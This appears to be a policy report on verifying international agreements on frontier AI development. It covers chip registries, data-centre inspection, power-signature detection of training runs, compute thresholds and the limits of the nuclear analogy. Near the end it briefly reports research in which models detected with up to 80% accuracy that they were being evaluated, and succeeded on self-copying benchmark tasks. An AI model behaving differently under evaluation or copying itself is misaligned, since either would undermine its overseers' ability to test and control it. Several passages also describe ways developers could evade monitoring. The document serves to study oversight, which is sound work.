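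Aviation and shipping remain popular examples. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes how their international bodies combine common standards with audits and accident investigations, but concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy them. Hausenloy and Dennis reached the same conclusion three years earlier. France's national AI commission still recommended a new body with stronger powers, a World AI Organization that would write binding standards for AI systems and for the people who audit them.

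### Inspecting companies and data centres

Belfield wants the agency to examine AI projects directly. His International AI Agency would have a dual mandate like the IAEA's. It would help countries obtain and use frontier AI, and it would also set safeguards and monitor the companies and data centres that train the models. He thinks it could concentrate on the world's five to ten largest companies, because nobody else could afford a frontier training run.

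The agency would depend on national rules. A company would notify its government and submit a risk assessment before any training run above a compute threshold, which Belfield puts at 10²⁶ FLOP and expects to rise. Later, the government might require the company to get permission, much as regulators already do for rocket launches. Belfield would prefer to regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but developers often discover these only after training. Compute is a cruder measure, but a government can apply it before training begins.

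The international part would grow in five phases:

1. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, evaluate a new generation of them.
2. The institutes share data and methods, and the tests they agree on become the first common standards.
3. Governments use international AI summits to agree on levels of risk and the safeguards each level requires.
4. The agency checks whether companies have kept their published promises, and tries out remote monitoring of chips that does not reveal what they are computing.
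5. Auditors visit the largest data centres and inspect randomly chosen chips for tampering.

Belfield expected the first phase in 2025, but he treats on-site inspection as a long-term goal. The IAEA took more than a decade after opening to adopt its standard agreement on comprehensive inspections. Starting slowly would give governments time to learn how to inspect without stealing secrets. But the new agency could detect little in its early years, when it would depend on what companies chose to publish.

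He expects China to stay out, because it is hostile to American chip controls and the West fears Chinese espionage. An agency of American allies could still prevent its members from undercutting one another on safety. But it could not tell the United States what Chinese companies were doing or reassure China about American ones.

### Chips as the reason to join

Belfield's agency would offer its members the advanced chips that countries need to train frontier models, a stronger incentive than the nuclear technology the IAEA could offer. Under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to export large quantities of these chips to any state that had not satisfied the agency's safeguards. The NPT contains a similar rule for nuclear material and equipment.

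Members would first give each chip an identity number and record its owners in a register. Belfield thinks the register could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would then randomly check that chips were at their registered locations, and manufacturers would later build security features into new chips. Members would cut off states outside the agency only in the last step.

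The threat could work because so few companies can make advanced chips. Some steps in the supply chain have a single supplier, whereas each sensitive item in the nuclear trade has at least six manufacturers. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country could not stockpile enough to ignore the agency for long. The restrictions would not affect ordinary electronics, since only about one chip in 400,000 is the kind they would cover.

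Export controls have shown some limits of this leverage. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly capable model in January 2025 despite severe restrictions on its chip supply. Gomes also cites a smuggling ring, broken up by the US Justice Department, that had moved at least $160 million in Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about eight months.

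At roughly $31,000 a chip, that sum would buy about 5,000 H100s. If each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, about half its peak speed, they would take more than seven months to reach Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Smuggling on that scale would weaken his scheme but not ruin it. It would be a much bigger problem for a treaty with a limit a hundred times lower, because the same chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days.

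Gomes himself wants an agency that would play a role like the IAEA's while leaving open-weight models available for anyone to download, run and alter. Only 39 countries host large public cloud facilities, and 30 of those offer the chips used for AI, so many others depend on downloaded models if they want AI under their own control. The agency would rely partly on security checks inside the chips that run these models.

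This would give poorer countries a better reason to join than a promise of chips they cannot afford. It also addresses a danger that the rules on large training runs don't cover. Researchers have removed a model's protections with as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Gomes accepts that chips already in use, which lack the necessary checks, would remain a problem during the transition.

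### A treaty to halt the most dangerous development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, thinks that AI far more intelligent than people would probably cause human extinction if built with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), therefore proposes a treaty to stop development, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, which could admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate inspections.

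The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban is very strict, since DeepSeek's model of January 2025 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

To enforce the limits, members would track new AI chips and search for all existing ones, using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the monitored chips.

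Sixteen H100s at the speed assumed above would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which gives inspectors a reasonable chance of noticing. The same chips would reach 10²² FLOP in only a week. A small laboratory could therefore own a legal cluster, skip the approval process for a medium-sized run and probably avoid detection.

The treaty would also ban some research, which is probably its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years 10²² FLOP would achieve what took 10²⁴ at the start, and nobody would be monitoring runs of that size. Members would therefore prohibit research that advanced general-purpose AI or made cheating easier. They would interview the people capable of doing it, who number in the thousands or tens of thousands by the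 proposal's estimate. If the ban held, the compute limits would stay effective for much longer. But an idea is far easier to hide than a data centre, and governments could abuse their power to question scientists.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty could help authoritarian governments, expose secrets and deprive people of useful AI. They answer that a handful of people controlling superintelligence would be an even more dangerous concentration of power. This answer is persuasive only to readers who already think superintelligence is fairly close. They also admit that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, and suggest starting with measures that build trust.

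States that broke the treaty would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, other members could take further steps to disrupt the prohibited work. The proposal compares these steps to past interventions against weapons programmes. The attacks on Iran show the risk of such intervention, because they left the IAEA unable to monitor the country's uranium.

### The designs compared

| | Chidambaram | Trager and colleagues | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
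|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the agency inspects | Every AI laboratory and company | National governments and their regulators | The largest AI companies and data centres | Owners of AI chips, and researchers |
| What triggers an inspection | A method that surpasses human intelligence | A country's need for certification | A very large training run (10²⁶ FLOP at first), plus random audits | More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, a run above 10²² FLOP, or suspicion |
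| What access inspectors get | Registered details, and the laboratory itself if necessary | National rules and how well regulators enforce them | Company documents, remote checks on chips and, later, data centres | Continuous access to chips, and interviews with researchers |
| Why states would join | To avoid a race and share the benefits of AI | To keep exporting goods that involve AI | To buy advanced chips and share in frontier AI | Fear of extinction, access to permitted AI, and pressure from the United States and China |
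| What follows a breach | A ban on building superintelligence if attempts to control one fail | Loss of certification and import bans | A halt to the run and penalties for the company; no more chips for a state that does not comply | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the work |

### One undeclared model under two agencies

Suppose a company fills a data centre with 20,000 H100s and secretly trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the speed used above, the run takes just under four months. The country where it happens belongs to an international agency and has promised to regulate runs of this size.

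Trager and colleagues propose an agency that only certifies countries and does not monitor data centres itself. The national regulator would have to discover a prohibited training run, perhaps through an employee's report or an unusually high electricity bill. If the regulator then stopped the run and punished the company, the country would have done what it promised and should keep its certificate. The agency might only have to confirm that the system worked.

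The harder case is a regulator that never looks for the training run, or that finds it and keeps quiet because the government wants the model. Assessors might discover the failure at their next review by comparing the country's laws with its enforcement record, but by then the company could have released the model. The country would lose its certificate, and other members could ban its AI-related exports. A ban would hurt many businesses that had done nothing wrong, as well as their foreign customers. Governments might impose one on a small economy, but they would hesitate to cut themselves off from American software.

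Belfield's agency would have a better chance of catching the company during the run once the agency had reached its last phase. The register would show 20,000 advanced chips at the site. Remote checks could reveal that the chips were busy even though nobody had declared a large training run, and auditors could visit to see whether anyone had tampered with them. The government would have to halt the run and penalize the company. In its early years, the agency would probably miss the run because it would only read what companies published.

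If the government refused to act, the agency would report that the country no longer met its safeguards, and the other members would stop selling it chips. The 20,000 chips already in the data centre would keep working, unless manufacturers had built in a remote off switch. The company could finish this model and perhaps another before its equipment became outdated.

The effect of the punishment would also depend on the country. The United Arab Emirates imports its advanced chips and would suffer quickly. The United States is home to Nvidia, which designs the H100, so the other members would have to withhold the manufacturing and equipment that Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea provide, cutting off their main partner. Belfield's scheme relies on American leadership to make the threat credible, and it would be weakest against an American company that the US government had decided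 to protect.

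## What could inspectors of AI development count and check?

An AI model is a computer file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. Inspectors cannot weigh a model or seal it. The chips used to train it are easier to supervise, so most proposals for inspecting AI development start with compute.

### Why chips are the easiest thing to count

Advanced AI chips are expensive, and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the bottlenecks in their production. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. An agency could therefore start by counting chips at a handful of factories.

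Most AI chips go to a few countries. Gomes cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's AI clusters, and China about 15%. An agreement between those two governments would cover roughly nine-tenths of the total.

Large data centres are also easy to spot. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts, and the building that houses them needs cooling equipment that looks far too big for it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one program for detecting data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones.

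The owners of AI chips have been easier to trace than the data centres that house them. The research group Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located the data centres of only 15%, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a fuller search to leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That gap is serious because 10,000 of those chips, if they were as fast as H100s, could reach Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months.

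### Three IAEA tools and their AI counterparts

Nuclear inspectors rely on much more than radiation detectors. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme. She asked how complex each counterpart would be to build, whether several governments would have to cooperate, who would want to run it, and whether it could start within a year. She then examined three cases in detail.

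She rates an open-source database as highly feasible. The IAEA's version searches the web twice a day for news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts that match nuclear keywords. Software tags each item by country and facility, and analysts correct the tags and discard irrelevant items. An AI version could collect model releases, patents and shipping records for chips. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company. Epoch AI already does part of this work by using building permits, company documents and satellite images to find data centres.

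Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some states send the IAEA extra information, such as trade data, or report monthly when the rules require only annual reports. AI companies already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Krawec suggests adding known cases of misuse, the results of attempts to break the model's protections, and summaries of the compute used. The companies would have to agree, though the threat of legislation might persuade them.

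The third case is a hardware inventory, modelled on the itemized list of nuclear material that a plant must submit. A data centre would confidentially send an inspecting body a list of its chips, servers, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec gives this a low rating because no central authority could demand the list.

These ratings reflect how easy each tool would be to introduce. Ranking the tools by the strength of their evidence would almost reverse the order. A database mostly contains what companies chose to publish, and a company controls everything in its own voluntary report, but an inspector can go and count the items in an inventory.

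The tools are more useful together, and Krawec recommends checking them against one another, as the IAEA does. If a company declared 30,000 chips at a site whose building permit showed cooling for 60,000, an inspector would have good reason to ask about the difference.

### Following a chip from the factory

An inspector needs a factual claim to check, such as "This building contains 30,000 chips, and none of them trained a model between March and June." *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats writing such claims as an early step in any arrangement between the two countries.

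*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature. The table draws on those ratings and more recent experiments.

| Method | What it could show | What it could give away | State of readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | How many chips a company is buying, and for which site | Proposed; feasible in the near term |
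| Data-centre inspection | That the chips are there, and how they are connected | The building's layout and hardware design | Feasible now, but no AI treaty provides for it |
| Usage logs | Each customer's chip-hours, power use and data traffic | Who the customers are and how active they are | Cloud companies already keep them for billing |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a chip ran | Little, unless the security fails | Available for single chips; not ready for treaty use on large clusters |
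| Rerunning part of a training run | That the declared work produced the declared model | Code, data and weights, unless the check takes place on a sealed computer | Proposed |
| Power sensors | Whether chips are training a model or serving users | When the chips are busy, and how busy | Laboratory tests and simulations |

With a chip registry like the one Belfield proposes, inspectors could test from a distance whether a chip was where its owner said. A trusted server would send the chip a coded challenge, which the chip would sign with a secret key and return. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 km of the server. A slow reply proves nothing, because the chip might be far away or the connection might be bad. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million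 over several years. The H100 chip already has security features that could support the method.

During a visit to a data centre, inspectors would count the chips and compare serial numbers with the registry. They would also trace the cables, because chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly. Ansari considers ordinary inspections possible today. The strictest kind, with visits at short notice, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet practical.

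Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that many of the ideal technical checks are not yet feasible, but that inspectors with enough physical access can often do without them. For example, an inspector standing beside a rack of chips can see that it has no power.

Companies will worry that inspectors will spy on them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that governments have accepted similar risks before. Nearly all disclosed the locations of their nuclear power facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker expects the secrecy problem to be manageable if engineers first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing what is on them. But governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they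 feared nuclear war, and in 2023 Baker thought AI was a much lower priority for them.

### Finding out what the chips did

A registered chip in the right building can still be used for forbidden work, and usage logs are the simplest evidence of how it has been used. Cloud companies record how many chips each customer used, for how long and with what network connections, because they bill from those figures. The logs are weaker evidence when a developer owns the data centre, since the developer then writes them. A customer can also divide its work among several providers, so each provider's logs show only part of it.

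Ansari found in April 2026 that the European Union, the United States and Britain had relied on figures that developers reported themselves. None had an independent technical way to check whether a figure was accurate or whether a developer had left out a training run.

With hardware attestation, the chip itself would produce the record. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software is genuine, and it can then sign a statement about the program it is running. An inspector can verify the signature without seeing the model or the data. Nvidia sells a version of this to protect customers who rent its chips in the cloud.

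Ansari thinks the current technology is better suited to single chips than to the thousands that train a frontier model. Researchers have also repeatedly broken similar protections on ordinary processors. The approach requires trust in the manufacturer as well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among its severe security problems, and China, for example, might doubt a signature from an American chip.

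A tamper-proof meter that counted FLOP inside each chip would be more useful still. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop the meter, and another four years to get it into enough chips. Even if chipmakers began now, inspectors could not rely on such meters until the 2030s.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a training run from its results. A check of this kind could go as follows:

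1. The developer declares the code, the training data and the amount of compute it plans to use.
2. During training, the chips regularly save a copy of the model's weights and calculate a hash of each copy. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
3. The inspectors receive the hashes, so the developer cannot rewrite the history of the run later.
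4. The inspectors choose a few stretches of the run at random. A computer that both sides trust starts from one saved copy, repeats the training and should arrive at the next copy.
5. The inspectors add up all the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time.

If the fourth step succeeds, the declared training probably took place. That step would not detect a second, secret run on the same chips, so the fifth step is needed too. Both steps still need research. Chips do not always give exactly the same result twice, and Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could design code or data to fool a partial rerun.

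Other designs would put the instruments outside the chips, where the operator cannot reprogram them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Inspectors would hold only the hashes, but could later demand the original data behind a random sample and have a sealed facility check it. If an operator falsifies one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96), however much traffic there is.

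Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could produce a demonstration in a few months. The device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out through the cables, but it would not stop the training itself. Guards would still have to make sure that nobody carried the model out on a disk.

Checking electricity use needs even less cooperation. When thousands of chips train a model, they all calculate and then all exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated readings from a data centre's main meter. Their method detected at least 96% of training runs that made no attempt to hide, with a 1% rate of false alarms. Against the best disguise they found, it still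 detected training at least 87% of the time over a full day, and in small-scale tests that disguise multiplied the compute needed for training by roughly two or more. The results are promising, but readings from a real data centre may be messier than simulated ones.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a related idea on a real chip. A sensor clamped around the power cable first recorded the current the chip drew during normal, permitted work. A program then flagged any later readings that differed. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds. The test involved one chip and a very small model. It also showed that an operator who secretly trained a model during the inspectors' first recording could cause the program to treat training as normal and miss it later.

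### The arithmetic of one training run

Inspectors can estimate the compute in a declared run from two numbers: the model's parameters, which are the adjustable values that training sets, and the tokens, or pieces of text, that the model trains on. The usual rule of thumb is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to change each parameter takes about four more. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only these "active" parameters.

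Training a model with 500 billion active parameters (5 × 10¹¹) on 33 trillion tokens (3.3 × 10¹³) therefore takes 6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 3.3 × 10¹³ FLOP, or about 10²⁶. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 30,000 chips complete the training in about 96 days, and 10,000 chips take about 290 days.

The speed is the least certain of these figures. Chips lose time waiting for data, and they work faster when they use less precise numbers. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the rate assumed earlier for smuggled chips, the 30,000 chips would need only 39 days. An inspector who knew the number of chips but not how the developer used them could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

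That uncertainty matters when inspectors compare the compute a company declares with what its chips could have done. Over 96 days at the slower rate, the data centre can do 10²⁶ FLOP. The company might declare 6 × 10²⁵ for training and 3 × 10²⁵ for answering customers' questions, which leaves 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained. If the inspectors know the chips' real speed only to within 10%, their margin of error is also 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the EU's AI Act, training a model with that much compute is enough for regulators to presume that it poses a "systemic risk".

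Nuclear accountants have the same problem at reprocessing plants. In both cases, inspectors need evidence that does not depend on the total. If a company said its chips were serving customers at night, a power meter that detected the power pattern of training would reveal a secret run that the accounts could not.

### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

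The number of chips needed falls just as quickly. To finish in 96 days, a developer would need 30,000 chips now, 5,000 in a year, about 830 in two years and about 140 in three. After eight months, the run would fit on fewer than 10,000 chips, the size below which satellites no longer detect sites reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of many commercial buildings. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. Inspectors could miss even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner is hiding it.

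Estimates of this progress differ. MIRI's treaty proposal assumes that the compute needed falls to a third each year, which would leave one-ninth after two years instead of one thirty-sixth. If an agency planned for this slower rate and the faster one turned out to be right, its limit would be four times too high after two years.

How much this matters depends on which danger is the concern. Companies at the frontier will probably use better algorithms to build more capable models, so their training runs may remain enormous and easy to find, and a limit on the largest runs would then still restrain whoever is ahead. But if the concern is a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, more and more people will be able to afford to train a model that has it, and eventually nobody will be able to watch them all. Even at the frontier, the limit already misses some models,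 since Anthropic reported in December 2026 that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Regulators could revise the compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel lower it whenever a new model matches an older one's test results with less compute. The European Commission can already change the EU's figure without a new law. Some experts want it raised to 10²⁶ FLOP because the number of models above 10²⁵ keeps growing. A lower threshold covers more of the danger but also far more people. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, which an agency could plausibly visit every year, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than a tenth of a megawatt.

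### Ways around a limit on training compute

A developer could spread a training run over many small sites. Thirty buildings with 1,000 chips each have the same capacity as one building with 30,000, but none would stand out in a satellite image. Training has usually needed very fast connections between chips, but newer methods exchange much less data. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, over ordinary internet connections. The model in the example above has fifty times as many active parameters, so this is not yet an easy way to build a frontier model. An agency could prepare by counting every chip a company owns or rents, wherever it is, instead of setting a limit for each building.

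Anyone who downloads or steals a finished model gets its abilities without doing the training that inspectors were watching. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and people can run the smaller ones on a home computer. Gomes points out that EU guidelines put duties on someone who modifies a model only if the change is significant, and the changes that remove a model's protections need so little computing that they fall far below that threshold.

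A developer can also stay under the limit during the main training run and improve the model later. Ansari describes four ways to do this. Fine-tuning gives an existing model extra training on a particular task. Distillation uses a stronger model's answers to teach a weaker one. The developer can also enlarge a model after its first training, or let it use more compute on each answer. MIRI's treaty has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for training after the main run. Extra compute per answer is harder to police, because it looks the same as serving more customers.

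### What inspectors could still check

If training compute became a poor guide to what a model can do, inspectors could still count chips, because few factories would make them and new chips would be as easy to trace to their buyers as before. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking new chips and monitoring known ones would both remain workable as thresholds fell, though the cost would rise. Searching for hidden chips would become unworkable first. This is a strong argument for starting a registry early, because someone may later have to search for any chip sold without a record.

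Inspectors could confirm that a data centre was switched off, which takes no knowledge of algorithms. That would be enough to verify a complete halt, but it would not help much with an agreement that allowed some kinds of AI work and banned others.

Inspectors could also detect large-scale use, because serving a model to hundreds of millions of people, or running many copies of it as automated researchers, takes a lot of chips however little compute its training used. Baker and colleagues suggest a rule under which a developer must test a model for specified dangers before deploying it widely. Inspectors could then compare hashes to confirm that the model on the company's servers was the one that passed. They would need tests good enough to find the dangers, but they would not need to know how much compute had gone into the model.

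The remaining evidence comes from people, since a secret project needs engineers and any of them can talk. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work as three of their six main ways to verify an agreement, and the first two need no new technology. Their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If AI does most of the work and a dozen people can run a project that once needed hundreds of engineers, inspectors have far fewer people who might talk.

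## Does the comparison with nuclear technology hold?

Many proposed methods for inspecting AI, and many arguments for having inspectors at all, draw on nuclear practice. Critics answer that a bomb and a computer program have too little in common. Using nuclear history as a warning requires less similarity than using nuclear oversight as the model for a working institution.

### What 43 works took from nuclear history

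Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that draw on nuclear history to give advice about AI. She kept the 43 that dealt mainly with AI risks or governance, engaged properly with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. Her criteria favour works by people who found the comparison worth making, so the review is a better guide to how researchers use the comparison than to how many accept it.

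She sorts the works by the problem they address. Some cover the early years, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible but nobody had built one. Others cover rivalry between great powers. A third group covers international institutions and agreements, and most discussion of an "IAEA for AI" belongs there. The newest group covers domestic safety rules, including the principle that a nuclear operator must show in advance that its risks are below a set limit.

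Her main finding is that several uses of the comparison do not depend on the two technologies being alike. One is to warn AI developers. The philosopher Toby Ord studied the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and found that Soviet spies got past its security. He concluded that even an AI project guarded as closely as Los Alamos would have rivals close behind it, so developers should not leave safety research until the last moment.

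Writers on AI policy also borrow concepts from nuclear history. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted "mutual assured destruction" into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a state refrains from seeking dominance because its rivals could sabotage its AI infrastructure. The radical proposals of the 1940s also make it easier to discuss radical proposals now.

The IAEA relies on certain facts about nuclear material and the states that hold it. An AI agency modeled on it would need similar facts to be true of AI, or a way to work without them.

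### Software that anyone can copy

Soon after Guterres and OpenAI's leaders called for an AI agency, the British think tank Chatham House published a rebuttal, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023). Afina and Lewis call the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful, with Iraq as the exception. This overstates the record, because inspectors also missed Syria's reactor. Afina and Lewis attribute the success to physical materials. Nuclear weapons require special materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of these. AI, by contrast, is general-purpose software meant for mass use, and open-source releases make it even harder to contain.

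Belfield replies that this describes a finished model, not the process of making one. Training a frontier model takes very expensive equipment and a lot of electricity. He compares it to enriching uranium in centrifuges, an industrial process that inspectors can watch.

The reply is good, but it depends on training continuing to need large data centres. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. Algorithms have since improved quickly, and start-ups have trained small models over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models still need large data centres, but both trends would make inspection harder if they continued.

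The reply also fails once training ends, because anyone who obtains the finished model can copy it. Hatz notes that even Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on chips, accept that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. Theft was a realistic worry in 2024, when Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

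The general-purpose part of the objection is harder to answer. Nuclear technology also has civilian and military uses, but inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 5% or less, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. With AI, the same model may teach chemistry to students and help a poisoner. According to one work in Hatz's review, the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles shows that verification becomes easier when engineers make permitted and restricted systems technically distinguishable. Developers of general-purpose models have no obvious way to do that.

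The critics are right that inspectors cannot control finished models the way the IAEA controls plutonium, but their objection is much weaker against a plan to monitor large training runs.

### Companies in the lead

Governments ran the first nuclear programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI. This difference need not prevent inspections. The IAEA makes its agreements with states, which then impose the rules on whoever operates the plants. Belfield proposes that governments likewise impose rules on five or ten AI companies, and deny large numbers of advanced chips to any that refuse. He also thinks companies would see some benefit in common rules, which would spare them from sending a dozen governments the same information in a dozen formats.

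Private companies' lead in AI is a bigger problem because of the influence and expertise it gives them. Gomes lists capture by industry among the risks that any AI governance body would have to deal with. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and rates frontier companies' voluntary commitments lowest. Under these commitments, the companies define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results. Britain's AI Security Institute has its own expertise, but Rost points out that it cannot force a company to hand over a model or stop a release.

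An international agency that relied on the same goodwill would have the same problem. The part of this objection that still holds is mostly about timing, since national governments need legal power over the companies before they can promise foreign inspectors anything.

### Disagreement about the danger

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made it obvious what nuclear weapons could do. But Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. They thought fear of one was drawing attention away from harm AI was already doing, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

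Belfield answered a year later that the main governments already agreed to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security. He accepted that scientists disagreed about future models, but argued that testing would help because it can show whether a particular model makes it easier to build a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

Testing has since produced some of that evidence. Rost cites the British institute's findings that frontier models can complete cybersecurity tasks at the level of a professional with more than ten years' experience. The models also succeeded on over 60% of benchmark tasks that test whether a model can copy itself, although the institute thought self-copying unlikely outside the laboratory under current conditions. Afina and Lewis's statement about the evidence was fair in 2023 but is now dated.

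Governments have not united as Belfield hoped. According to Rost, the United States and Britain declined to sign the statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and the United States withdrew from commitments to test models jointly with other countries' institutes.

Nuclear history also suggests that shared fear is not enough to bring about international control. Governments knew in 1946 what an atomic bomb did, but the Baruch Plan still failed. Hatz's review includes a study by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both saw an advantage in keeping the weapons from spreading. By that reasoning, the United States and China could agree about the dangers of AI and still refuse inspectors if either expected to win the race. The objection still holds, but governments lack agreement about their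 interests at least as much as about the science.

### No equivalent of 8 kilograms of plutonium

The IAEA's significant quantities are based on physics. A country needs roughly 8 kg of plutonium for a bomb, the same amount as in 1957. Nobody has agreed on a comparable quantity that would make an AI model catastrophic.

Belfield's substitute is a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. By his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, and another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030. His threshold was five times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 1/2,000 of the largest training run he thought possible by 2030. A model might become dangerous somewhere in that range, but nobody can tell where from the threshold.

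Testing models would assess the danger more directly, but Rost finds that this is mainly where the comparison with nuclear technology fails. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, whereas an evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. An inspector can also weigh plutonium without knowing how to design a bomb, but a tester may struggle to judge a model that knows more than they do. Rost also cites research in which models detected with up to 80% accuracy that they were being evaluated.

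The IAEA cannot prove that a country has no secret nuclear plant, because there may be sites its inspectors have not seen. An AI inspector might not know everything a model can do even with the entire model on a computer in the office.

The same amount of compute trains a more capable model each year, so a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow increasingly capable models. This is the strongest objection to an "IAEA for AI". A defender of the threshold could reply that rules often set arbitrary limits. Drivers accept a speed limit of 100 km/h, though nothing special happens at 101, and states could likewise agree on 10²⁶ FLOP because they can check it. But driving at 100 km/h is equally dangerous every year. Even if an agency could certify that a country had kept to a compute limit, that would not show that the country's models were safe.

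### Treaties take years

The IAEA was established more than three and a half years after Eisenhower proposed it. Suppose negotiations to control an AI ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train began today and lasted as long. If the required compute fell to a third each year, as MIRI assumes in its treaty proposal, it would be about fifty times lower by the end. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, it would be about 600 times lower, or roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

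Guterres wants safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). But even in that time, the compute needed would fall to between a third and a sixth of its current level.

Belfield recommends starting small. The IAEA's first safeguards applied only to research reactors and small power reactors, and inspectors extended them as they gained experience. He accepts that the institutions he proposes might take years or decades to build. That slow pace is harder to accept for AI, because the technology would keep changing while inspectors learned about it, whereas plutonium stayed the same.

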